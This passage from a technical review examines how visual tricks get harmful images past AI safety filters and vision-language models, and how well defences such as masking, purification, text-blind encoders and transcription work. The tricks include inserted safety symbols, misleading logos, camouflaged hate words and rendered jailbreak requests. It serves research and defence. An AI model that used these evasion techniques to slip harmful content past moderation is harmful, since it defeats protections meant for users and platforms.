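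A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Treating the two sets of pictures as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 26 percentage points for the increase. It is harder to determine how much of the increase the symbols caused.

The team generated the pictures with and without a symbol separately, asking the generator to draw the symbol rather than pasting it onto a finished picture. The extra instruction can change the rest of the image, so some pictures may have passed because they were less explicit. Their similarity to the original request fell slightly, from 0.2762 to 0.2715 on a CLIP-based score, but that change is too small to show whether this happened.

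The two conditions also seem to differ in the number of attempts. In the paper's pseudocode, the part that adds symbols can generate another picture when the image filter blocks one, but the part that rewords prompts does not use the image filter. Extra attempts alone would raise the pass rate. If each picture had an independent 59% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of two passed would be 83%. Real attempts are not independent, because the filter will block some requests however many pictures the generator makes, so the calculation shows only that this effect could be large.

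For the other filters, the study does not compare pictures with a symbol against pictures without one:

| Image filter and prompts | No symbol | One fixed symbol | Symbol chosen for the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-2B, reworded prompts | 59.0% passed | not reported | 75.5% passed |
| InternVL2-2B, original prompts | not reported | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, original prompts | not reported | 51.5% | 59.0% |
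| GPT-4o, original prompts | not reported | 40.5% | 47.0% |

The last three rows show that choosing a symbol for each picture works better than always using the same one, but not that either works better than no symbol. GPT-4o may have passed 40% of these pictures without any symbol, in which case the fixed symbol had no effect. Two simpler filters, one a conventional image network and the other built on CLIP, passed about 96% of pictures from the full attack. These tests also had no comparison without a symbol, so the pass rates may mostly reflect weak filters. The same is true of a larger test with 2,000 prompts, in which InternVL2-2B passed 69.5%.

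The team's more detailed test of different symbols used only 20 prompts, which is too few to rank the symbols. Without a symbol, 9 of the 20 pictures (45%) passed. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 26% to 66%, and a single picture changes the measured rate by five points.

To explain the effect, Chen and colleagues used a version of CLIP to measure how similar the pictures were to eight phrases describing safe images and eight describing sexual ones. Adding a symbol raised average similarity to the safe phrases from 0.211 to 0.216 and lowered similarity to the sexual phrases from 0.217 to 0.209. Both shifts were statistically significant, but they were about the same size as the ordinary variation between pictures, or smaller.

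Even so, small shifts can change the result of a classifier that only compares two similarities, as Q16 does. On average, the pictures without a symbol were closer to the sexual phrases by 0.006, and those with a symbol were closer to the safe phrases by 0.007. A filter that labelled pictures by the closer group would label an average picture without a symbol unsafe and an average picture with one safe. But this version of CLIP was not the filter in the experiment, and the pictures could again have differed in more than the symbol. The measurements fit the team's explanation, but they don't rule out that the generator produced milder pictures.

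Together, the results make it plausible that safety symbols weaken InternVL2-2B as a filter for sexual images. They do not yet give a reliable estimate of the effect's size or show whether it occurs in Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o.

### Does the classifier understand what the symbol means?

A person who understands a certification mark knows what it certifies. A mark for electrical equipment gives no information about nudity, and a no-entry sign does not make a picture more suitable for children. A classifier that relied on what these symbols mean would ignore both when judging sexual content.

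The 20-prompt test is weak evidence that InternVL2-2B does not respond to the meaning of "safe". Chen and colleagues tried 20 standard safety signs from five groups, including warnings and prohibitions, and pictures with each sign passed the filter more often than pictures without one. If the filter had responded to the meaning of "safe", prohibition signs should have helped less, or not at all. The evidence is weak because all 20 results share one baseline of 20 pictures. If the filter happened to block unusually many of those, every sign would look effective.

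The logo experiments support the same conclusion. The logos that made classifiers label memes "harmless" had no visible connection with harmlessness. In later tests by Qraitem and colleagues, the connections were visible but loose. Red-and-white designs made models more likely to answer "Japan", and medical symbols made them more likely to classify a person as elderly. A classifier can use such associations to guess what a web page is about, but not to work out what a symbol implies about the picture beneath it.

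Current models do respond to the meaning of written claims. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, an instruction to give a particular answer changed far more of GPT-5.4's and Sonnet 5's verdicts than random words with the same number of characters did. The specialised detector Ivy-xDetector followed labels whether they were true or false. When the team added labels with the correct answer to 100 images it had misjudged, the detector corrected 64% of its verdicts, compared with 38% after random words.

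Some inserted claims sway models more than others. When the inserted text was a file path implying that a real photograph was AI-generated, GPT-5.4 changed 80% to 83% of its correct verdicts, depending on the dataset. A path implying that a fake was real changed only 17% to 26%. In one of the team's examples, a model treated the first kind of claim as evidence and dismissed the second as misleading. A model can therefore read a claim without accepting it. *Dressed in Authority* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that official-looking layouts make models treat harmful input as more trustworthy.

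*Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six moderation classifiers on 39 images that openly show hate symbols such as swastikas. Q16 flagged 33 of them, Stable Diffusion's safety checker 9, Google's SafeSearch 6 and OpenAI's omni-moderation 1. The stated coverage of SafeSearch and omni-moderation does not include hateful images, which may explain their low scores. Q16 only labels an image "unsafe", so its high score does not show whether it can distinguish one symbol from another.

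### When people notice a message that the classifier misses

An attacker may also want a message that people notice but the classifier doesn't detect, rather than a conspicuous badge. Image generators can arrange the buildings, trees or people in a scene so that they form a word or symbol. The message is easier to see from a distance, where the details blur.

Qu, Yang and colleagues tested the same six classifiers on 967 such pictures containing hate symbols. Q16's detection rate fell from 85% for openly displayed symbols to 25%, and none of the others detected more than 4%. Q16 flagged only 26% of the 783 pictures in which annotators recognised the symbol straight away, so poor visibility to people does not explain the low rate. Nine vision-language models did worse than Q16, and the best of them detected about 10%. When the team asked such models to describe what was hidden, the models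 failed even on simple shapes such as digits.

*When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger test, CamHarmTI, with more than 4,500 posts. Each picture contains a camouflaged word that completes a visible sentence, and the post becomes harmful only when the reader combines the two. In one type, objects such as shells spell out the word. In another, slight changes in brightness form the letters. In the type most difficult for models, the positions of things in the scene, such as people on a beach, form the word. As a control, the test also presents the text in plain black letters on white.

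| Share of hidden words recognised | Plain text | Spelled with objects | Changes in brightness | Formed by the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 90.6% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7% | 84.4% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | 97.7% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 100% | 73.7% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| People told to look for a word | not tested | 97.0% | 98.25% | 95.75% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B, an old model, scored highest of the 12 on words formed by the scene, at 2.1%. The paper's abstract attributes this figure to GPT-4o, but the results table does not. The models read the plain version well, so their failure comes from the camouflage, not from the vocabulary or the task.

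The human figures come from four people who knew that every picture contained a word and inspected 300 posts each. A fairer comparison with everyday use comes from 114 other participants, who did not know about the hidden words and only judged whether six posts were harmful. When the scene formed the words, they recognised 71% of posts as harmful on phones and 64% on desktop computers. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were 8% and 6%, compared with 68% and 93% on plain text.

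Some models classified posts as harmful without recognising the word. LLaVA-1.5-13B classified 39% of these posts as harmful but recognised only 0.4% of the words. It must have based its verdicts on something else, such as the visible part of the sentence, so counting only harmful verdicts would have overstated its ability to recognise the words.

The weakness seems to lie mainly in the image encoder. Recognition of these words stayed below 1% when Qwen2.5-VL grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, with most of the increase in the language model. Showing models a few solved examples hardly helped either. But when Li and colleagues trained only the encoder of the 7-billion-parameter version on 1,500 camouflaged pictures, its recognition rose from 0.5% to 89.3%, without a noticeable loss on a general test. Training just the encoder's early layers worked almost as well. After training, these layers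 gave weight to larger areas of the picture, which is necessary for seeing letters that span the whole scene.

The improvement applies to new pictures made by the same methods, but an attacker could use a different camouflage. CamHarmTI consists of harmful posts, so it cannot be used to measure how often the trained model would wrongly report hidden messages in ordinary photographs.

A simpler remedy is to give the model a less detailed picture. Reducing the resolution improved recognition of both changes in brightness and words formed by the scene, much as stepping back helps a person. Qu, Yang and colleagues had good results from blurring the picture and then increasing its contrast. Removing detail may also erase small writing, so an operator would have to check both the original and the reduced version.

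### Can masking or cropping restore the verdict?

In *SLANT*, Qraitem and colleagues tested two methods meant to reduce the influence of conspicuous symbols while leaving the rest of the picture alone. Neither requires retraining the classifier.

One is to classify ten crops of the picture and average the results. The system takes a crop from each corner and one from the centre, and adds a mirror image of each. If *M* gives the classifier's scores for a crop *x*ᵢ, the final scores are

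*p* = (1/10) · Σᵢ *M*(*x*ᵢ).

A logo is usually small, so some crops will not contain it. If it raises the "harmless" score by *b* in each of *k* crops and has no effect on the others, it raises the average over the ten crops by *kb*/10. Averaging therefore removes four-fifths of the effect of a logo that appears in two crops. Several logos in different parts of the picture will appear in more crops, so averaging removes less of their effect.

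The other method, masking, uses OWLv2, an object detector that can search for things described in words, to find logos. The system then covers each logo with a black rectangle before classification. This removes the symbol completely, but only if the detector finds it.

On hateful memes, masking restored more of the lost accuracy than cropping did. A crop can separate a meme's caption from the face or object it refers to. Even on memes without an added logo, cropping lowered the share of hateful ones that the classifiers caught. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by object, cropping generally worked better, probably because a single object often fits inside a crop. The better method for a safety filter therefore depends on the harm it is meant to detect. For example, a crop may show enough to identify a nude figure but not a hateful joke. In some of the tests, neither method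 fully restored performance.

A third approach is to tell the model about the symbol. In their work on web artifacts, Qraitem and colleagues added a description of the inserted text or graphic to the prompt, or had LLaVA describe it before answering. This reduced attack success by up to 15%. It helped least with graphics that contain no text, which are hard to describe in a way the model can connect with its mistake. Text remained the most effective kind of artifact even with the description.

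Chen and colleagues propose masking as a defence against safety symbols too, and suggest that it could recover up to 16.5 percentage points of the lost blocks, but they did not test it. The figure is the difference between the pass rates with and without symbols, so masking would have to undo the whole effect without causing other errors to reach it. If some of the increase came from milder pictures or extra attempts, masking could not recover that part. They also suggest giving less weight to small, high-contrast areas that do not fit the scene. They did not test this either, and they acknowledge that such a method can confuse ordinary captions and product logos with inserted symbols.

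Masking could also hide evidence from filters that look for hate symbols, because a detector searching for logos may find and cover an extremist group's emblem. An operator could classify both the original and the masked picture and block it if either verdict is "unsafe". The original would still show any openly displayed emblem, and the masked copy would stop a misleading badge from helping an unsafe picture pass. Neither team tested this rule, which would require a second classification and might add false alarms caused by the black rectangles.

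## Can the image be cleaned, or the encoder hardened, so that inserted content loses its effect?

Masking a logo helps only if a detector finds the logo first. Other defences process every image the same way, or change the encoder, so that inserted content has less influence wherever it is. How well these defences can work depends on what the attacker inserted. A defence can in principle remove pixel noise without visibly changing the picture, but removing a written request or a meaningful scene also removes content the model is supposed to see.

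Mild cleaning is also unlikely to make a written request unreadable. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 vision-language models in *Reading ≠ Seeing* and report that such models read text in images almost perfectly but recognise font styles poorly.

### Removing noise from the image

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *BlueSuffix*, combine three defences that need no access to the model's internals. One of them cleans the image with an existing method called DiffPure, which first adds random noise in many small steps:

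*x*ₛ = √αₛ · *x*ₛ₋₁ + √(1 − αₛ) · ε.

Here *x*₀ is the incoming image, ε is random noise, and αₛ sets how much of the previous image remains. A diffusion model then removes the noise. The noise masks the faint pattern the attacker computed, and the model is unlikely to restore it because it was trained on ordinary pictures. The model will tend to restore large letters and badges, however, just as it restores faces and buildings.

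On LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, purification alone cut the success rate of one noise attack from 75% to 45% and of another from 57.5% to 42.5%. As expected, it had almost no effect on two attacks that manipulate only the written prompt. The request accompanying the image was itself harmful, and LLaVA-1.5 sometimes answers such requests without any attack, so the remaining 45% doesn't show that the noise survived purification. On a different set of harmful requests, the model answered 34% when the picture was an ordinary one.

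The other two defences act on the text. One uses a language model to rewrite the user's request in more detail. The other appends a short suffix generated by GPT-2, a small model trained with rewards for suffixes that led to harmless answers. Together, the three defences reduced the success rate of the noise attacks and text attacks to zero. They reduced the success rate of an attack that manipulates both image and text from 61.0% to 4.7%. Without the image purifier, the rate was 15.4%, so cleaning the image still helped when both text defences were in place.

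The defence modestly reduced LLaVA-1.5's ability to answer harmless prompts. The model answered 81.6% of 500 such prompts properly without a defence, 78.8% with the purifier and 78.0% with all three parts. When an attacker who knew the defence repeated the combined attack on the cleaned inputs, the attack's success rate rose by only one percentage point. That attacker does not seem to have computed noise specifically to survive another round of cleaning, which would be a harder test.

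None of the six attacks in these experiments put a written request into the image. In principle, purification works against pixel noise but leaves rendered text, implied meanings and clearly visible symbols intact.

### Training the encoder to ignore noise

Instead of cleaning each image, a defender can train the encoder to give a noisy picture nearly the same vector as the clean one. Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, did this with CLIP and called the result Sim-CLIP+. For each training image, they computed noise that changed every colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 255. If *R*_c is the clean image's vector and *R*_p the noisy one's, training minimises

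*L* = −½ · [cos(*R*_p, sg(*R*_c)) + cos(*R*_c, sg(*R*_p))],

where sg means that the training step treats the vector as a constant. Without sg, the encoder could reach a perfect score by giving every image the same vector, which would make it useless. The developer of a vision-language model can then swap the new encoder for the old one and leave the language model as it is.

Sim-CLIP+ lowered the success rate of a noise attack from 34.0% to 19.3% in a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters, and from 28.0% to 15.0% in a version with 13 billion. The tests used 25 harmful requests, and the attacker computed the noise on a different model, MiniGPT-4. The results therefore show resistance to noise computed on another model, which is easier to achieve than resistance to noise computed against Sim-CLIP+ itself.

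Hossain and Imteaj also tried HADES, an attack that combines rendered text, a harmful generated picture and noise. The training lowered its success rate on violent requests from 96.0% to 72.3% in the smaller model and from 84.0% to 64.1% in the larger one. Most of these attacks still worked because the training can counter only the noise. Performance on ordinary tasks changed little. The smaller model's captioning score fell from 118.9 to 115.3, the larger model's rose slightly, and both answered questions about pictures a little better than before.

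### Replacing image features with entries from a fixed list

Noise attacks exploit the fact that image vectors, unlike word vectors, can take any value. Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *Q-MLLM*, a paper presented at the security conference NDSS in 2026, give images a fixed vocabulary like the one for words. The encoder divides a picture into 576 patches, and the system replaces each patch's vector *h* with the nearest entry in a learned list of 16,000:

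*h̃* = *e*_k, where *k* = argminᵢ ‖*h* − *e*ᵢ‖².

Noise that is too weak to bring *h* closer to a different entry has no effect. Attackers usually compute noise by measuring how the model's output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. The replacement blocks this method because tiny changes don't alter which entry is chosen. But the team needed to pass such measurements through the replacement step to train the lists, and used an approximation to do so. An attacker with full access to the model could use the same approximation.

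A second list, with only 128 entries, serves as an image safety classifier. The system matches the vector of the whole image to one entry. Beforehand, the developers run about 50 example images from each harmful category and 500 neutral ones through the encoder and record which entries they match. If more than 60% of the examples that match an entry belong to one harmful category, the system refuses every later image that matches that entry.

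Q-MLLM resisted 98.4% of jailbreaks on average, but only 75.9% of what the team calls toxic image attacks. In the noise jailbreaks, the user's written request is harmful, so the language model can refuse it as usual once the noise has lost its effect. In the toxic image tests, the user makes a harmless request for a description of a picture that shows, for example, pornography or a knife. There is no noise to remove, and refusal depends almost entirely on the 128-entry classifier. It led to refusals for 92% of pornographic images, but for only 65% of bloody scenes and 63% of insulting gestures. The system wrongly flagged 3.6% of neutral images. The team did not test attacks that use safety symbols, although a badge could conceivably move the picture's vector to a neutral entry.

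More surprisingly, Q-MLLM resisted 96.6% of attempts on FigStep, a test that puts the harmful request into the picture as writing, compared with 43.0% for LLaVA-1.5. Zhao and colleagues say this is because replacing the vectors degrades the harmful content. If so, part of the protection comes from poorer perception, and the test cannot distinguish refusing a request from failing to read it. The same loss would affect harmless writing. Q-MLLM averaged 78.9 on POPE, which asks whether objects are present in photographs, compared with 83.3 for LLaVA-1.5, but was more accurate on illustrated science questions, at 66.2% against 61.2%. POPE does not test reading, so it does not show how well the model would read a receipt.

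### Covering part of the picture and asking what the user wants

Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *AMIA*, divide the image into 16 tiles and black out the three that have least to do with the user's text. A separate encoder, φ, turns each tile *v*ᵢ and the text *T* into vectors, and the tiles with the lowest similarity

*s*ᵢ = cos(φ(*v*ᵢ), φ(*T*))

are the ones that disappear. Noise usually works as a pattern across the whole picture, so removing some of it can disrupt the rest. The model then receives an instruction to state the request's essential intention in one sentence, with attention to safety and law, before it answers. Neither step requires training, and together they add about 14% to the running time.

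Across three open models and four sets of attacks, average defence success rose from 52.4% to 81.7%. The instruction accounts for more of this than the masking does, at least on the one set of noise attacks for which the team tested the parts separately:

| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | Noise attacks resisted | Accuracy on ordinary visual questions |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40.4% | 64.3% |
| Three random tiles masked | 58.6% | 59.3% |
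| Three least relevant tiles masked | 60.1% | 62.7% |
| Intention analysis only | 78.5% | 63.7% |
| Least relevant tiles masked, with intention analysis | 89.5% | 63.0% |

Random tiles disrupted the noise almost as well as carefully chosen ones. Choosing tiles carefully mainly helps keep the model useful, because it avoids covering what the user is asking about. Across three general tests and three models, accuracy fell by about two percentage points on average. The largest loss, 3.3 points, was on school science diagrams, where the answer can depend on a small label in a corner.

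Masking can weaken pixel noise. It may also cover a badge unrelated to the question, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. It is unlikely to cover a request written in the image, because the user's text usually refers to that writing, which makes those tiles relevant. Any protection against rendered text or implied meaning therefore has to come from the intention analysis, which depends on the model working out what the image and text mean together.

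AMIA often fails on MM-SafetyBench, where the harm comes mostly from a generated picture with a key phrase written in it. It resisted only 42% to 51% of requests there, and for Qwen2-VL, a simple reminder to behave responsibly did better (46.8% against 42.2%). Part of the gap between MM-SafetyBench and the other three test sets comes from the scoring. On MM-SafetyBench, the team counted an attack as successful unless the model explicitly rejected the request. On the other sets, it counted an answer as safe if the content was not plainly prohibited, even if the model engaged with the request without any warning. The average of 81.7% combines results scored under both rules.

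Such differences make it risky to rank defences by their published figures. The next table gives attack success before and after each defence, always on a LLaVA model of about 7 billion parameters or a close equivalent.

| Defence | Pixel noise | Harmful content visible in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure purifier alone | 75.0% → 45.0% | not tested |
| Sim-CLIP+ | 34.0% → 19.3% | 96.0% → 72.3% |
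| AMIA | 62.3% → 36.1% | 76.9% → 56.7% |
| Q-MLLM | 73.8% → 0% | 35.2% → 3.5% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column come from the same benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, and the same undefended model, LLaVA-1.5, but AMIA reports an attack success rate of 76.9% and Q-MLLM reports 35.2%. On FigStep, AMIA reports the lower rate, 16% compared with 57% in Q-MLLM. Different judges and scoring rules can therefore shift a result by about 40 points, which is more than some of these defences lower the attack success rate.

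### Switching off the parts of CLIP that read

The methods described so far do little against misleading words that anyone can see. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) counters such words by finding the components that carry written text into CLIP's summary of an image and switching them off.

CLIP processes an image in layers, each with several attention heads. A head gathers information from some patches and adds it to other vectors, including the summary vector that represents the whole image. To find where written words enter the summary, the team first put the name of a wrong object on each picture and trained simple classifiers to identify either the real object or the written word from the summary after every layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose gradually for the object. For the word, it was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half, and ended above 99%.

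To find the heads responsible, the team added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention fell there. If *A*_h,t(*x*) is the attention that head *h* gives to patch *t* of image *x* when it updates the summary, the head's score is

*T*_h = Σₓ [Σ_{t in text} *A*_h,t(*x*) / Σ_t *A*_h,t(*x*)].

A program then goes through the heads from the highest score down. It switches a head off if this improves accuracy on images with misleading text, and otherwise leaves it on. It stops before accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row have brought no improvement. For every head in the final set *C*, the encoder then uses

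*H*_h(*z*) = 0 for all *h* in *C*,

where *H*_h(*z*) is what the head would have added to the summary vector *z*. The heads still pass information between patches as before. In five versions of CLIP, the set contained between 8 and 29 heads, or 4.5% to 10.1% of the total.

On photographs with a wrong name printed on them, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points, with the second-largest version going from 46.7% to 68.8%. On photographs of real objects with handwritten notes stuck to them, it rose by 9 to 31 points, although those sets contain fewer than 200 pictures each. Accuracy changed by less than one point on the same kind of photographs as in the first test but without added text. The largest loss on any ordinary test was 1.7 points, for one version asked to identify aircraft.

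The total attention that one of these heads gave to the patches separated pictures with added words from the originals with an AUROC of 0.887. The team found watermarks and copyright tags in originals that scored high, so the head responds to writing in general, including writing that was already in the picture. A classifier trained to find the added words did so perfectly, but it labelled many ordinary pictures with real writing as text-free because it had learned what the team's own insertions looked like.

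Hufe and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence, which runs a text detector on each picture and blurs any text it finds. It beat Dyslexify, which switches heads off, by 2 to 11 points on all five versions of CLIP, and barely affected ordinary pictures. The detector has to run on every image, whereas Dyslexify changes the model once and adds no computation afterwards.

The team did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence, arguing that the usual gradient methods cannot optimise printed words. An attacker can still search by trial and error, as Qraitem and colleagues did to find misleading logos in a large collection.

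### Finding the heads without labelled pictures

Dyslexify needs pictures with known object labels to decide which heads to switch off. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They train a small network to break each head's output into separate features, then find the images that activate each feature most. The images that activate a feature for ducks resemble one another, while those that activate a feature for writing, such as shop signs, book covers and watermarks, have little else in common. Heads whose features respond to unusually dissimilar images are therefore probably the ones that process written text.

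The method can also leave these heads on until they are needed. The team measures how strongly a head contributes to the summary on ordinary pictures without text, which gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For a new picture with contribution φ, the encoder switches the head off only if

(φ − μ)/σ > θ,

where θ is a threshold chosen in advance. The next table gives averages over five versions of CLIP.

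| Objects correctly identified | Ordinary pictures | Mixed set of misleading labels | Handwritten notes | Signs and captions added by an image editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 57.7% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 71.4% |
| Label-free, always on | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 75.3% |
| Label-free, only when needed | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 74.8% |

The new method is better on these three attack sets, but the two methods tied at 70.9% on a fourth set of 110 pictures. According to the abstract, the new method lowers performance on ordinary pictures by no more than 1%. That is true on average, but the largest encoder lost 3.3 points when the heads were always off, and 0.4 points when the encoder switched them off only as needed.

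Liu and colleagues also found almost the same heads whether they used scrambled letters or real words. The heads respond to the look of writing rather than its meaning, so rewording a label should not get around the defence. Unusual handwriting, strong distortion or very faint letters might get around it. Neither team tested badges without writing, and these heads may not process such badges at all.

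Dyslexify has a more basic weakness in vision-language models. It protects only the summary vector, but models such as LLaVA pass the patch vectors, which still contain the writing, to the language model. Liu and colleagues therefore switched off the selected heads for every patch in three recent families of models and asked questions about pictures with misleading text. Accuracy improved slightly in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL and did not change noticeably in InternVL3.5. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads worked about as well on easy and medium questions. The strong results for CLIP are thus relevant mainly to classifiers that use CLIP's summary vector, such as Q16, and even for those classifiers the evidence comes from recognising objects and skin lesions, not from safety filtering.

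### What a text-blind encoder gains and loses

Suppose an operator builds a safety filter on a text-blind version of CLIP. As a simplification, let the filter's score be *o* + *w*, where *o* comes from the objects in the picture and *w* from any writing, and suppose the filter blocks every image that scores above zero. Making the encoder blind to text sets *w* to zero. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

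| Image | *o* | *w* | Filter that reads | Text-blind filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a weapon with the label "toy" | +2 | −3 | −1, passes | +2, blocked |
| Harmful instruction written on a plain page | −1 | +3 | +2, blocked | −1, passes |
| Shop receipt | −1 | 0 | −1, passes | −1, passes |

Making the encoder blind to text fixes the first case but causes the second. The second is especially dangerous when the filter protects a vision-language model with its own encoder, because the model can read the instruction that the filter missed. The filter passes the receipt either way, but an assistant that used the text-blind encoder could not tell the user the total. Dyslexify lowered accuracy on a test of reading single words by 8 to 30 points, and in the smallest encoder it fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. Hufe and colleagues say their models are unsuitable for tasks that require reading.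 Liu and colleagues did not measure the loss of reading accuracy for their method. Blurring all detected text has the same drawback, and an assistant that receives the blurred copy cannot read the receipt either.

As with masked logos, an operator could check both versions and block the image if either scores above zero. In the example, this catches the weapon and the written instruction but still lets the receipt through to an assistant that can read it. Neither team has tried this approach.

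A single encoder might be able to either ignore printed text or read it, as instructed. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes one that receives an instruction with the image, which determines whether it represents the object or the words printed over it. Telling it to ignore text made it more robust to misleading labels, and it could still read text when asked.

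Better language models may also reduce the need to make encoders blind to text. *SCAM* (2025) reports that misleading text affected versions of LLaVA and Gemma 3 less when their language models were larger, and that larger versions of LLaVA also read text better. But it cites another study in which models that read better were less resistant to misleading text. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a photo agency's logo still changed many of GPT-5.4's verdicts.

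## Does transcribing the image into text let a guard see the request?

A defender can use a vision-language model to turn the picture, including any text in it, into words that any text-only guard can screen. This is an alternative to making a filter ignore text, and it requires neither a new guard nor access to the model's internals.

### Describing the picture and answering without it

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed an early version of this idea, called ECSO, in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, based on two observations about five vision-language models. On VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful written questions paired with harmless pictures, four of the five models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time, but all five did so almost every time when the pictures were removed. The models were also good at recognising harmful answers. LLaVA-1.5 judged its own answers with more than 95%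 accuracy, and the picture made little difference to its accuracy.

ECSO combines the two observations in four steps. Let *F* be the model, *v* the picture and *x* the user's question. Each *P* is a fixed instruction wrapped around the material in brackets.

1. The model answers as usual: *ỹ* = *F*(*v*, *x*).
2. The model judges whether that answer is harmful: *s* = *F*(*v*, *P*_check(*x*, *ỹ*)). If it finds no harm, the user receives *ỹ* and the process ends.
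3. Otherwise, the model describes the picture: *c* = *F*(*v*, *P*_describe(*x*)).
4. The model answers again from the description alone: *y* = *F*(∅, *P*_answer(*c*, *x*)), where ∅ means that it receives no picture.

The third step includes the user's question because a general caption may omit details needed to answer it. In one example, a general caption of a photograph of two elephants left out their positions, which the model needed to answer the question, and the model answered wrongly.

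On eight harm categories from MM-SafetyBench, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5's share of harmless answers by 42.2 percentage points, to 90.3%, for requests written in the picture, and by 37.6 points, to 86.4%, for generated pictures with a written phrase. The paper gives the starting rates as 31.7% and 32.1%, but these don't match the gains it lists. The starting rates it reports for each category average 48.1% and 48.8%, which do match.

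Leaving out the picture in the last step accounts for part of ECSO's safety gain. On VLSafe, 91.8% of LLaVA-1.5's answers were harmless without the picture, compared with 85.6% when it received both the picture and the description. The last instruction probably helps too, because it tells the model to be "HARMLESS and ETHICAL". With ECSO, the model was safer on requests in pictures than it was without ECSO on the same requests in plain text (81.9%).

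ECSO wrongly flagged at most 4.6% of the questions in three general benchmarks. A false alarm leads to a second answer instead of a refusal, so the models' scores hardly changed. However, few of these questions resembled harmful requests.

Gou and colleagues acknowledge that ECSO depends on the language model's ability to recognise and refuse harmful text. Its measured effect also depends on the test. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that ECSO had almost no effect on disguised written requests until they attached an image, even a blank one.

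Later defences change how the text is produced. *DefenSee* (2025) transcribes several processed versions of the picture, adds the output of a text-recognition tool, and assesses the threat mainly from the resulting text. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026) uses a single prompt that tells the model to copy the text exactly, including typos, then judge whether it is harmful, and only then answer or refuse. This needs no separate guard, but the model under attack must screen the request itself.

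### Transcribing, restating and screening again

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested transcription in front of existing guards, in the study *Blind, Not Weak*. Their system has three steps:

1. **Transcription.** The vision-language model copies out all the text in the picture and describes everything else in one sentence. The system joins this transcript to the user's written message to form a combined text, *r*.
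2. **Restatement.** The model restates *r* as a plain request, *d*, without answering it. This is meant to undo disguises such as code or mathematical notation.
3. **Re-screening.** The guard checks *r* as well as *d*, and blocks the input if either looks harmful.

Without the third step, the guard checks only *d*. If the guard passes the input, the model answers using the original message and picture, whereas ECSO's second answer relies on the description.

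Joining the message and the transcript lets the guard check them together. When the team split requests between the message and the image, 34% succeeded without a defence and 28% with WildGuard, a text-only guard, on its own. With transcription and restatement, 5% succeeded.

The main experiment used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, each disguised in eleven ways. Five use only text and turn the request into mathematics, formal logic, classical Chinese, a simple cipher or computer code. The other six put the request in a picture, as a list, a flowchart, faint writing, partly covered writing, a key phrase, or pieces scattered over a grid of harmless questions.

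The team ran these attacks on two open models, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and InternVL3 with 8 billion, and tested five guards with each. WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and ThinkGuard read only text, while GuardReasoner-VL also reads images. To measure over-refusal, the team sent 300 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, each as text and as a picture.

### How much more does the guard block?

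The study's main result is that text-only guards blocked none of the requests in pictures without transcription, and 67% to 90% with it. The detailed results for WildGuard include two exceptions. It blocked 52% of the key-phrase attacks on its own, because part of the request remained in the written message. It blocked only 29% of the requests scattered over a grid, even with transcription and restatement.

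Transcription and restatement have different effects, so the team also measured them separately by giving WildGuard several versions of the same inputs and counting how many it blocked. One version reworded the transcript without trying to decode it, to show how much rewording alone mattered. The figures are for Qwen2.5-VL, averaged over the six image attacks.

| What WildGuard received | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
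|---|---|---|
| Written message only | 9% | 0% |
| Raw transcript | 92% | 69% |
| Transcript, reworded only | 42% | 46% |
| Transcript, restated as a plain request | about 69% | about 48% |

The raw transcript gave the guard the most information, with about 80% of the important words in the original request, compared with 40% after restatement. Restating the request removed evidence of harm, but it also made harmless requests look less suspicious.

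The same trade-off appeared in the model's final answers. In a separate test with WildGuard, five image attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time on average when the guard checked the raw transcript, and 12.0% when it checked the restatement. Over-refusal was 76% with the transcript and 57% with the restatement. An operator can therefore leave out the restatement to block more image attacks, if users can tolerate more refusals.

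Transcribing the image raises block rates much more for some guards than for others. The next table shows the increase for each guard when it received the raw transcript.

| Guard | Rise for harmful requests | Rise for harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 points | 9 points |
| ThinkGuard | 69 points | 26 points |
| WildGuard | 84 points | 69 points |
| Qwen3Guard | 80 points | 70 points |
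| GuardReasoner-VL (reads images) | 17 points | 28 points |

WildGuard blocked 14 percentage points more of the harmful requests than Llama Guard 3, but its false-alarm rate also rose by 60 points more. Both guards received transcripts from the same model, so the difference comes from how each classifies borderline text. For GuardReasoner-VL, which could already process images, transcription added more false alarms than correct blocks.

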